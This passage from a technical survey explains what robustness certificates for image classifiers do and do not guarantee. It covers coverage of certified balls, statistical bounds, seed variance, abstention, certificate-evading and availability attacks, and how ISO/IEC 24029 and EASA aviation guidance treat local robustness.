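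The uncovered points nearest to x are now just outside the larger ball, and a third ball can cover them. In the example, a ball of radius 0.3, centred 0.3 from x on the side away from the second centre, raises the certified radius of x to 0.44. The nearest uncovered points then form a ring (in higher dimensions, a sphere) where the surfaces of the larger ball and the third ball meet. One more ball can cover only part of this ring, and the number needed to cover all of it grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, so Cullen and colleagues stop at three balls.

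The method enlarged the radius for more than 80% of Tiny ImageNet images, by about 5% on average. It took between 1.1 and 8 seconds per image, compared with 0.12 seconds for the ordinary certificate. Because the search keeps the best of many sampled radii, anyone who needs the stated confidence should certify the chosen centres again with new noise samples.

### How little the balls cover

The proofs give no information about the network's answer outside the certified balls, and new images almost always fall outside them. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the L∞ distance from every MNIST test image to its closest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, and most were much farther apart, so even with a radius of 0.3, none of the 10,000 balls around the test images would contain another test image. For CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues report a smallest L2 distance of 3.61 between differently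 labelled images, more than three times the largest commonly used radius, though images of the same class may be closer.

Even a second photograph of the same scene can fall outside the certified radius around the first. If independent camera noise has a standard deviation of one pixel-value step (1/255), two ImageNet-sized photographs of an unchanged scene are typically 2.15 apart in L2 distance, more than twice the commonly used radius of 1.0.

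Natural images probably fill only a thin part of the input space. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models them as a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space, and considers an attacker who can start anywhere on the surface and move up to ε in L2 distance. To rule out every such attack, the proofs would have to cover all points within ε of the surface, not only the surface itself.

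Balls of radius ε can cover the whole surface and still miss nearly all the points within ε of it. Suppose the surface is a flat two-dimensional sheet in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space, with certified inputs on a grid just dense enough for their balls to cover the sheet. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound, the balls contain at most 0.1% of the volume within ε of the sheet. For a ten-dimensional sheet, the share is at most about four trillionths. The shares are this small because an image on the sheet midway between certified inputs is barely inside a ball, so it inherits a certified radius close to zero.

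If the certified radius is r and every natural image must inherit a radius of at least ε, each image must lie within r − ε of a certified centre. With r = 1.0 and ε = 0.5, a grid covering a ten-dimensional sheet with sides of length 10 would need about 10¹⁵ centres, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. This calculation concerns only what the proofs cover, and the network may well be robust in many places outside the certified balls.

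### Covering every input when there are only a few numbers

Some networks have so few input variables that a verifier can cover every possible input. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition have five. Cutting the range of each variable into 20 intervals divides the whole input space into 20⁵ = 3.2 million boxes. At 10 milliseconds per box, checking them takes about nine hours. The boxes don't have to be centred on test inputs, so the result doesn't depend on which inputs anyone collected.

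A verifier can't prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a box if a decision boundary passes through it. If the boundary lies at a fixed value of one input, it passes through about one box in 20. The verifier can split those boxes into smaller ones, or instead prove that every answer the network gives within each box is acceptable.

For a CIFAR-10 image, merely halving every range would take 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so inputs of this size need a statistical argument.

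### From the test set to the population

Suppose 640 of 1,000 test inputs are both correctly classified and certified at a radius ε. If the test inputs are independent draws from the population that the system will receive, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit on the population's certified accuracy. With probability at least 1 − β, it is no lower than

p − √(ln(1/β) / (2n)),

where p is the measured share and n the number of test inputs. For 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and the second term is 0.039, so the limit is 60.1%.

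Hoeffding's inequality is simple but somewhat loose. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Cohen and colleagues use to count votes, also works here and gives a higher limit. The table shows both for a measured share of 64%.

| Test inputs | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| 1,000 | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| 10,000 | 62.8% | 63.2% |

Many certification papers test only 100 images, and the small sample matters most when the share of images certified is low. Durand and colleagues certified 7 of 100 CIFAR-10 images for camera turns of up to 5°. From this result, Clopper–Pearson gives a lower limit of 3.3% for the share of the population that would be certified, while Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful lower limit.

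The limit applies to a share of the population, so finding out whether a particular new image belongs to that share requires running the verifier on that image.

### A bound that holds for every attacker in the ball

Certified accuracy also limits how much damage an attacker can do on average. Mangal and colleagues consider an attacker who receives inputs drawn from a distribution and changes each by at most ε, using any rule, including a random one. Their theorem states that the network's accuracy on the changed inputs is at least its certified accuracy on the original distribution. The proof has four steps:

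1. By assumption, the true class is constant within ε of every original input. The right answer for a changed input x + δ is therefore the true class of x.
2. Accuracy under attack is then the share of inputs for which the network still gives the true class of x at x + δ.
3. That share is at least the share for which the network gives the true class of x everywhere in the ball.
4. Every input that is correct and certified belongs to the share in step 3.

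In the example, with 95% confidence, no attacker limited to ε can push average accuracy below 60.1%.

The theorem also assumes that inputs with different true classes are at least 2ε apart, which already follows from the constant-class assumption in step 1. If two such inputs were 2ε apart or closer, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would have to belong to both classes.

If the true class changes within ε of some inputs, one can subtract their share from the bound. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87%. They could change the true class of 88% of the digits by hand, so subtracting that share leaves no guarantee.

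The attacker in the theorem can change an image but can't choose which image to start from, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who picks one from the 36% that are misclassified or uncertified.

### A small shift in the inputs

The inference also fails if the system receives inputs from a different distribution. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed that a small difference can be enough. They tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had been trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, on test digits with slightly altered contrast and background. People could still read the digits easily, and the network still classified between 98.1% and 98.5% of them correctly. The researchers then attacked the altered digits, reducing the maximum change allowed in proportion to the contrast.

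The network has no certificates, so the "inherited radius" in this table is the radius that would be certified around the altered digit if the original digit had a certified radius of 0.3. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Background | Strokes | Distance from original | Inherited radius | Attack limit | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
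| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 15.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 52.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 82.5% |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 95.5% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 | 99.95% |

The attack succeeds more often the further its limit exceeds the inherited radius. The success rate is about 10% when the two are equal and over 50% when the limit is only 0.04 larger. The network seems to be robust up to about 0.3 from the original digits and not much farther, which is roughly the distance it was trained to withstand.

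A counterexample rules out a certificate, so certified accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy measured under these attacks. For the unaltered digits, this upper limit is 89% at a radius of 0.3. For digits with white strokes on a background of 0.10, it is 17%, even at the smaller radius of 0.27. Zhang and colleagues found very similar results for networks with certified training.

An operator might not notice such a shift. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and distance from the training data, measured in the network's own features, did not reliably separate the altered digits from the originals. A developer who expects different lighting or a different camera should remeasure certified accuracy on images from the new conditions.

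### Selected and reused test inputs

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the developer fixed the network before looking at the test inputs. If the developer trains several networks and reports the one with the highest certified accuracy on the test set, some of its lead is probably luck. The developer can correct for this by measuring the chosen network again on fresh inputs or by dividing β by the number of networks compared. With 1,000 test inputs and a measured share of 64%, dividing β reduces the lower limit from 60.1% to 58.9% for the best of 10 networks and to 57.4% for the best of 300.

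The choice of inputs can also make the inference invalid. In the verification competition, for example, benchmark designers select the tasks. Video frames are a subtler case because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Suppose the 1,000 test inputs are 50 frames from each of 20 independent drives. The safe calculation treats each drive's average as one observation, so n is 20 and the limit falls to 36.6%.

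### Retraining and random seeds

Retraining changes the weights, so earlier certificates no longer apply. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether networks with the same design and training data have about the same certified accuracy. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten on images of the surface of Mars, where the task is to detect frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training.

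The networks had ordinary training, and each run stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars pictures. α,β-CROWN then tried to certify the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table gives the mean share of images certified across the ten networks, and its standard deviation.

| Images | L∞ radius | Average certified | Standard deviation |
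|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

On MNIST, the best and worst networks were as much as 83 points apart, while the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 points. A developer who certifies one network and deploys another from a second training run could therefore badly misjudge the deployed network and be unable to detect the mistake from the accuracy figures.

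The MNIST numbers look so extreme partly because of the radii. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the average share drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 of radius, so seeds that shift a network's typical radius by 0.001 can produce a standard deviation of this size. Plotting the share against the radius for each network, as Risse and colleagues recommend for comparing classifiers, would show this.

Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports a confidence interval. The largest improvement in those papers is 9.85 points, less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. Their conclusion that such improvements are probably unconvincing goes too far, because their networks had no certified training and their radii were tiny. MNIST results usually use radii of 0.1 or more, while the Mars radii are all less than a quarter of one 8-bit step.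 Their request that papers report the variation between seeds is still reasonable.

They also asked whether a network that does well on 50 of the images does well on the other 50. The correlation between the two halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST and, depending on the radius, between 0.31 and 0.83 on the Mars pictures. With only 50 images in each half, chance could explain much of why the Mars correlation is weaker. A network's certificates are valid however the developer chose it. Picking the best seed after verification, which Le and Cao argue against, is harmless if the developer then measures the chosen network on fresh images.

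### A new certificate for every input

Certifying each input as it arrives avoids the statistical assumptions. Suppose the system receives x, which an attacker may have changed by up to ε, and certifies it at radius ε. The unaltered input is within ε of x, so the network gives both the same answer. Mangal and colleagues state as a theorem that if certification succeeds, x is not an adversarial example. The proof doesn't require x to resemble any test input.

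The certificate holds only if the attacker stays within the perturbation limit, and it establishes only that the attack has not changed the answer. How often the network's answers are right still depends on the distribution of inputs.

An attacker can also try to make the check fail. If the original input has a radius of 2ε, every version within ε of it has a radius of at least ε. A check based on a Lipschitz constant can prove this smaller radius if it could prove 2ε at the original, because the attack can remove at most half of the margin needed to prove 2ε. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an L2 radius of 108/255. Under attacks of up to 54/255, it would therefore still classify at least 55.8% of the test images correctly and certify those answers on the attacked images. How the system should handle the remaining images is a separate design decision.

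### Definitions of global robustness

A stronger claim would cover every possible input. The simplest version requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same answer, which only a constant classifier can satisfy on continuous inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva give an example in which checking sampled points misses this failure. They trained a classifier on five numbers, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and its answer changes at about 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is 0.0054 from that boundary, so checks at the five points would suggest that the classifier is robust for every ε below 0.0054, but at the boundary itself it is not robust for any positive ε.

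They also put two copies of a network into one verification problem and searched for any two inputs within ε of each other that the network classifies differently. At ε = 0.001, the search took 1.8 seconds for an MNIST network and 51 seconds for a traffic-sign network. They concluded that any result declaring a network robust is necessarily incorrect. This is true of claims about all inputs, but a local certificate covers only inputs near a specified centre, so a decision boundary elsewhere doesn't contradict it. The pairs they found also need not look like digits or signs.

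One weaker definition limits the claim to a finite set of inputs or to certain regions. Izza and Marques-Silva object that nobody would need machine learning if the inputs were known in advance. Another definition limits how much the network's scores can change between any two nearby inputs. A Lipschitz constant bounds this change across the whole input space, including untested inputs, but the predicted class can still change near a decision boundary.

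Verifying a global property exactly is much harder than verifying a local one. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, existing global verifiers can't handle networks as large as local verifiers can. Developers therefore usually certify the inputs in a test set, which helps them compare networks but guarantees nothing about the balls around other inputs.

A third definition lets the network abstain, and requires only that two inputs within ε of each other never get different classes. In the one-dimensional example, abstaining on inputs from 0.6446 to 0.7446 achieves this for ε = 0.1. Larger networks can meet the definition by answering only when the received input has a certificate of radius ε/2. If two answered inputs are at most ε apart, their certified balls both contain the midpoint between them, so the inputs must get the same class. A network that always abstains also satisfies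 the definition, so a developer still has to measure how often the system answers, which again depends on the inputs it receives.

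## Relying on a certificate while the system is running

A system that certifies each input as it arrives has to do something when the proof fails. It may reject the input, call a person or, in a vehicle, slow down. Mangal and colleagues define the combined system as

F⊥(x) = F(x) if the certifier succeeds at x with radius ε, and ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ ("bottom") means that the system abstains. The check has to finish before anyone needs the answer, so they recommend Lipschitz networks for this job and consider smoothing and solver-based methods too slow.

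*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the check runs in the opposite direction from the attack. The attacker starts at the clean input and perturbs it, while the system has only the received input and must cover the clean one. The direction doesn't matter for a norm ball, because the distance is the same both ways, but it does matter for some semantic changes. Suppose a certificate covers any added blur up to a certain strength, and an attacker blurs a sharp photograph. A certificate around the blurred photograph covers even blurrier versions but not the sharp original, so it doesn't show that the blur left the answer unchanged. A certificate used while the system is running needs a perturbation set around the received input that includes the clean input.

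### Abstaining as an extra class

A Lipschitz network can have abstention built in. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo networks, which have one more score than there are classes. The extra score belongs to ⊥ and equals

the maximum, over every class j except the winner, of sⱼ + εLⱼ.

Here sⱼ is the score of class j, and Lⱼ bounds how much the winner's lead over class j can shrink per unit of change in the input. If the winner's score is above the score for ⊥, no other class can overtake it within ε of the input, and the network returns the winner. Otherwise it returns ⊥.

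In the linear example, the positive class has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6, the negative class has the score 0, and L is 5 under the L2 norm. With ε = 0.1, the score for ⊥ at (1, 1) is 0 + 0.5, which is below the winner's score of 1, so the network answers "positive". At (0.92, 0.92), the winner's score is 0.44, which is below 0.5, so the network abstains. It abstains everywhere within 0.1 of the decision boundary.

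No training example has the label ⊥, so ordinary training lowers the score for ⊥ on the training data, which enlarges the margins relative to the Lipschitz bounds. Ideally, the network then abstains only on inputs that don't resemble natural ones.

Some abstentions are unhelpful because the only doubt is between two similar classes. If a picture scores 5.0 for "wolf", 4.9 for "husky" and 1.0 for "teapot", a small change might swap the first two, but it would take a much larger one to move "teapot" into the top two. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) changes the test so that the network can answer when the set of top classes is provably stable, even if their order isn't. A variant allows this only for groups of related classes. The relaxed test suits a photo archive better than a road-sign reader, for which "30 or 80" is not a usable answer.

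### Answers without labels

Live inputs have no labels, so an operator has to use a test set to estimate how often certified answers are right. The estimate requires the share of test inputs that are misclassified but still certified, which papers often omit.

At an L2 radius of 36/255, Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy. A live system that used this network and answered only with a certificate would withhold a correct answer on 11.0% of clean test images. The network misclassifies another 7.3%, and the published figures don't show how many of those have certificates. If none do, the system abstains on 18.3% of the images and all its answers are right. If all do, it abstains on 11.0%, and 8.2% of its answers are wrong.

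Leaving abstentions out of a report can make a system look better than it is. *Robust Privacy* (2026) counts every smoothed query without a certificate as an abstention, since there is no radius to report at the stated confidence. When it tests resistance to attacks, it makes the model always return a label, so that an attack can't fail merely because the model abstained.

### Valid certificates for wrong answers

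An attacked input can have its own valid certificate, even when the classifier's answer is wrong. At (1, 1), the linear classifier correctly answers "positive" and has an L2 radius of 0.2. An attacker who moves the input by 0.3 straight towards the boundary reaches (0.82, 0.76), where the score is −0.5. The classifier now answers "negative", with a certified radius of 0.1. A move of 0.5 in the same direction would give the wrong answer a radius of 0.3, which is larger than the radius at the original input.

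There is a limit to this. If the clean and the attacked input get different answers, their certified balls can't overlap. With r and r′ as the two radii and d as the distance between the inputs,

r + r′ ≤ d.

A wrong answer with a large certificate therefore requires a large change, unless the network was already wrong on the clean input.

Cullen and colleagues' 2025 position paper concludes that certification alone cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, because both can have certificates. Their extreme case is a constant classifier, which has a certificate for every input at every radius, so neither the existence of a certificate nor its radius is evidence that the classifier's answer is right.

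Large changes do not always look suspicious. In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein altered images by far more than the certified radius while keeping them natural-looking, and the certified networks gave wrong answers with large certificates. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same on ImageNet with smaller changes. In one example, the clean image had a radius of 0.40. After a change with an L2 length of 4, the network chose a wrong class with a radius of 1.23. On the same image, the earlier attack needed a change of about 13 to produce a wrong answer with a radius of 1.14.

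When people compared images from the two attacks, they judged the newer attack's image more natural in 58% to 74% of cases, depending on the size of the change. Both images had been altered, so the study doesn't show how often someone would notice an altered image while the system is running. According to both papers, the certificates remain valid, but it is risky to treat a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

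Certificates can also help an attacker search. No change smaller than the certified radius can succeed, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip smaller changes. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this to find the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and it reduces the median size of the changes by more than 10%. An operator can withhold the radius from outsiders, but anyone with a copy of the model can compute it.

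In theory, fooling a system that checks each input exactly as it arrives is harder than running the check. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) studies a system that searches for a counterexample around every input it receives. If the search is exact, attacks within ε are impossible. An attacker who can make larger changes has to find an input around which the network misclassifies every point within ε. That problem is hard for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that contains NP and is thought to be larger, while the defender's check is NP-hard. Both results concern the worst case, so they don't establish that attacks on ordinary images are difficult. The successful attacks on smoothed classifiers are a reason not to rely on these hardness results.

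### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker who can't change a system's answer may still be able to make it abstain. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this a degradation attack in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Suppose the linear system requires a radius of at least 0.15 to answer. It answers at (1, 1), where the radius is 0.2. If an attacker moves the input by 0.1 to (0.94, 0.92), the classifier's prediction is still right, but the radius falls to 0.1, so the system abstains.

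A better verifier wouldn't help here, because there is a counterexample within 0.15 of the received input. The nearest counterexample to the clean input is 0.2 away, out of reach for an attacker limited to 0.15, but the system can't determine this because it doesn't have the clean input. Leino and colleagues conclude that any defence based on checking local robustness is over-cautious, whether or not the check is complete. Their attacks succeeded against leading certified defences, and Mangal, in *Research Statement*, describes the loss of usefulness as drastic.

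The remedy is to train and test for a radius of 2ε while keeping the live check at ε, since changing an input by ε reduces its radius by at most ε. Raising the live check to 2ε as well would not work, because clean inputs would then need a radius of 3ε.

Test-set results give an upper limit on the damage. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 64.4% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0. If the running system checks each input for a certificate at radius 0.5, an attacker limited to changes of 0.5 could make the system abstain on at most the difference, 12.0% of all images, apart from sampling error. That is nearly a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly with a certificate.

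How much this matters depends on how harmful it is to abstain. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) counts a wrong class anywhere within ε as an error, but counts an abstention as an error only if the input changed by at most αε, with α between 0 and 1. The reasoning is that a system may reasonably reject a heavily altered input but should answer on a nearly clean one. For a live check at ε, a correctly classified clean input passes this test if its radius is at least (1 + α)ε. Setting α = 1 gives the requirement of 2ε, and a developer who can tolerate more abstentions may choose a smaller α.

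Loose bounds cause further abstentions, some of which more computation can remove. In the live check Mangal describes, a fast sound method settles the easy inputs. If it fails, the system uses an attack to look for a counterexample, and runs an exact verifier only if the attack finds none. This saves time on average, but an attacker who can send many inputs that reach the exact verifier could slow the system down.

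Larger changes can also cause abstentions unintentionally. Vo and colleagues selected images that a smoothed classifier certified correctly, then used changes of length 2 to try to make it choose a particular wrong class. The classifier abstained on 84% of the images at σ = 0.5, but on only 8% at σ = 0.25 or 1.0.

An attacker can also interfere with training. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes networks with a hidden trigger that makes certification fail. The networks' accuracy and certified share looked normal on ordinary MNIST digits, but the certified share fell by up to 85 percentage points when the trigger was present. The attack worked even when the attacker could only tamper with the training data. Certifying clean test inputs at 2ε does not protect against a trigger that changes the input by more than ε.

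Any of these attacks can overload the fallback. A system that receives 100,000 inputs a day and abstains on 15% of them already needs 15,000 human decisions a day. If an attacker doubles the abstention rate, the reviewers may start approving inputs without checking them properly.

### The argument over false security

Cullen and colleagues conclude in their position paper that today's certificates may be closer to security theatre than to security, especially for users who don't know the technical details. Their earlier paper, *Et Tu Certifications*, also warned of a false sense of security.

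Mangal and colleagues defend live certification with the theorem that an input that passes the check is not an adversarial example. If the received input passes and the attacker stayed within ε, a network that is right about the clean input is also right about the received one, even if the attack is new.

The examples of wrong certified answers don't contradict this theorem. In the linear example, the attacker moved the input by 0.3, and the certificate for the wrong answer had a radius of 0.1. The two groups differ on whether to assume that the attacker stays within ε. Mangal and colleagues' proof explicitly uses that assumption, while Cullen and colleagues are concerned with users who see the word "certified" and don't know about the assumption.

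A larger ε would rule out larger attacks, but the system would soon decline to answer on most inputs. It would have to require a certified radius of 4 to exclude changes of length 4, like the one in Vo and colleagues' example. Hedayatnia and colleagues, who had the best ImageNet results at large radii, certified only 29% of their test images at a radius of 3.0.

The theorem is most useful where another part of the system enforces the limit on changes to the input, such as a service that compares each edited image with an approved original. Nothing enforces that limit for a camera on a public road, so Cullen and colleagues' warning matters more there. The wording is part of the problem, because people who see "certified" on a screen can easily draw the wrong conclusion. A longer but true message would be "no change smaller than 0.5 caused this answer".

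### What an operator may infer

A certified answer is the same one the network would have given on the clean input, provided that any change to that input was within the perturbation set. With smoothing, there is a small, stated chance that this is false. The operator cannot conclude that the answer is right or that nobody altered the input. Estimating how often certified answers are right requires labelled inputs collected under current conditions, and the estimate doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker chose.

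When the system can't certify an input, the input may be ambiguous, the bound may be loose, the check may have run out of time or samples, or someone may have attacked the input. The missing certificate doesn't show which of these is the cause, and it isn't strong evidence that the answer is wrong. For Hu and colleagues' network, at least 60% of the answers withheld on clean test images would have been right. A counterexample from a complete verifier shows that the received input is near a decision boundary, but not how it got there.

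A change in the rate of abstention can indicate a fault in the system or a change in its inputs. If a system normally abstains on 15% of inputs, the rate in a batch of 1,000 independent inputs has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, so a rise to 20% is very unlikely to be chance. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so their rate can vary more by chance. To find the cause of a rise, the operator can rerun a stored set of reference inputs. If the rate on those has also risen, the likely cause is the software, the weights or the hardware. If it hasn't, the incoming inputs have changed, perhaps because of weather, a dirty lens or an attack, and someone should inspect and label a sample of them.

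A steady rate of failed checks does not rule out an attack, because large changes to the input can produce wrong answers that pass the check. A fall in the rate can also result from a fault. A camera with a covered lens sends nearly identical black pictures, and the network may give the same meaningless answer for all of them and pass the check each time.

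## Local robustness in ISO/IEC 24029 and aviation guidance

A developer seeking approval for a system has to show an authority how a certificate fits with the other evidence. ISO/IEC 24029, a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks, covers this for any industry, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for aviation. Neither prescribes a radius or a certified accuracy, so the developer has to choose and justify both.

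### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of all methods | Technical report, March 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods, including verifiers | International standard, August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft for comment, December 2025 |

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), provides background and sets no requirements. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which is far more than a certificate could establish. It divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical methods, which measure performance on datasets, formal methods, which prove properties, and empirical methods, which rely on field trials and expert judgement.

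Part 2 is the one that matters most for local certificates. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) begins with the domain, the set of possible inputs to the network. The developer describes it by attributes, such as the size of a face in pixels, and should give each attribute limits. The standard then defines four kinds of property:

- **Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs vary over a domain. Local robustness is a stability property.
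- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies. A sensitivity requirement usually sets a threshold, which suits networks that output numbers.
- **Relevance** concerns which inputs influence the output most. For example, a developer might check that a network recognises vehicles mainly by their wheels. Experts can disagree about such results, so the standard recommends agreeing in advance on a way to settle disputes, such as a vote.
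- **Reachability** concerns a network that controls something over many steps, and whether it can reach certain states, such as a collision.

(A note under the definition of sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. This contradicts the definition and is probably a slip.)

A stability property can take two forms. The closed form is used to check whether the variation stays under a threshold, and the open-ended form is used to find the largest stable domain. For a norm ball, the first means checking a fixed ε and the second means computing a radius r.

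### What a stability criterion must state

A stability criterion is the rule for judging whether a stability property holds. Under Part 2, it must define at least the space of inputs, the space of outputs and the property expected. The standard's example of local robustness is a photograph that the network correctly classifies as a car. The requirement is that every image made by rotating it within 5 degrees also gets the answer "car". Written out as a criterion, this becomes:

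- Inputs: all rotations of this photograph from −5° to 5°.
- Outputs: the network's class labels.
- Property: the label is "car" for every input.

Checking the claim requires more than this minimum. The example leaves out the interpolation and padding rules, which can change the result. The three required items also omit the arithmetic and, for smoothing, the probability that the certificate is false.

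According to ISO/IEC 24029, the main drawback of local robustness properties is that a proof about one test image guarantees nothing about any other image. The standard also requires a stability criterion to hold throughout a domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". The two statements are compatible if each certificate's perturbation set counts as a small domain. A developer with 1,000 certified photographs can then claim stability on 1,000 small domains, but not on "daytime road scenes". An assessor should therefore check which domain a stability claim covers.

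A claim about the whole domain is more realistic when each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, because the developer can state the valid range of every input. Specifying which combinations of pixel values are valid images is much harder.

Part 2 also allows networks to be compared only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective for each. This rules out ranking a network certified at 2/255 above one certified at 8/255 on the basis of its higher certified accuracy.

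ISO/IEC 24029 provides a method but sets no pass mark, radius or minimum number of certified inputs. A supplier could follow it and still have a network with a certified accuracy of 5%. A buyer should therefore ask for the criterion and the result as well as a statement that the supplier followed the standard.

### The draft on statistical methods

The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers tests on data instead of proofs. It also lets the user choose the pass threshold, but requires the user to set and justify it before the assessment. If the measured drop in performance is below the threshold, the system counts as robust for the property tested. The user must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as poor light and noise, which separate certificates for each disturbance do not cover.

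The draft describes its sampling methods for estimating the probability of failure as "not sound", but able to explore the entire input space. They can do so only in the sense that samples can come from anywhere in the space. For an image network, the samples will still miss almost all of it.

Some results under Part 3 could be mistaken for certificates. One method estimates a local Lipschitz constant from samples and uses it to calculate a lower bound on the smallest input change that alters the network's answer. If the estimated constant is too small, the bound is too large, and a counterexample may exist within it. The draft recommends this method only for comparing networks. For adversarial robustness, it suggests attacking the test inputs with a fixed maximum change and counting the errors. The resulting accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower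 bound.

The draft carries a warning that it may change and that nobody may refer to it as an international standard. Anyone citing Part 3 should check whether a final version has replaced it.

### Stability and robustness in EASA's guidance

EASA published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It consists of numbered objectives, most with "anticipated means of compliance", the kinds of evidence EASA expects to accept. EASA may refer to the paper in individual certification projects, although it is not yet definitive guidance.

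Many of the objectives depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the machine-learning component is designed to work. Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters. These objectives bear most directly on local robustness:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set "model robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels" |
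| LM-11 | Analyse "the stability of the learning algorithms" |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" |
| LM-13 | Verify "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" |
| IMP-06 | Verify that implementation has not "adversely altered the defined model properties" |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Verify stability and robustness again for the model that will run in service |

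EASA uses "stability" for ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, and "robustness" for adverse conditions, such as fog, inputs from outside the ODD and deliberate attacks. ISO/IEC tends to call both robustness. The same certificate for an L∞ ball could therefore support LM-12 if the applicant justifies the radius by measured sensor noise, and LM-13 if the applicant justifies it by a limit on what an attacker can do.

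LM-11 concerns the training process, including the effect of random starting weights. A certificate for one finished network does not help meet this objective. Le and Cao's comparison of networks trained with different random seeds is closer to what LM-11 requires.

The ODD affects both the radius and the number of certificates needed. For LM-02, the level of perturbation should be representative of the ODD, so a customary radius such as 8/255 has to be justified by the actual operating conditions. For LM-12, verification has to cover the whole ODD, including edge cases, and no practical number of small balls can do this for images. EASA calls formal methods "promising" for LM-13 but says they currently appear to be limited to local evaluations.

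EASA also suggests using verifiers to search for adversarial inputs and then retraining the network on them. The retrained network needs new certificates.

The implementation objectives address the gap between the certified function and the deployed code. EASA lists fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd convolution among the optimisations a developer may make at this stage, provided the developer confirms that they don't affect the model's behaviour beyond agreed tolerances. In Jia and Rinard's study of rounding errors, attacks succeeded most often against the implementation that used Winograd convolution. A tolerance on the scores preserves a certificate only if the proof leaves at least that much margin.

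### From operating conditions to a perturbation set

A verifier cannot use an ODD that is described only in words. EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) describes a system that looks for dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. Its ODD includes pictures taken indoors and outdoors under "acceptable lighting and blur conditions". To certify robustness under these conditions, the developer would have to define "acceptable" numerically, such as by a range of brightness changes and a maximum blur kernel size. Each photograph would then have its own perturbation set within the ODD.

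The guidance doesn't prescribe how to define an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure and applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others defined for the same use. The added detail helps a verifier if it consists of numerical limits on the inputs.

### What ForMuLA and MLEAP found

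EASA has supported two projects that tested how far formal methods can meet these objectives. The first, with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, ended with a report in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the project's main demonstration, a deep-learning network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance.

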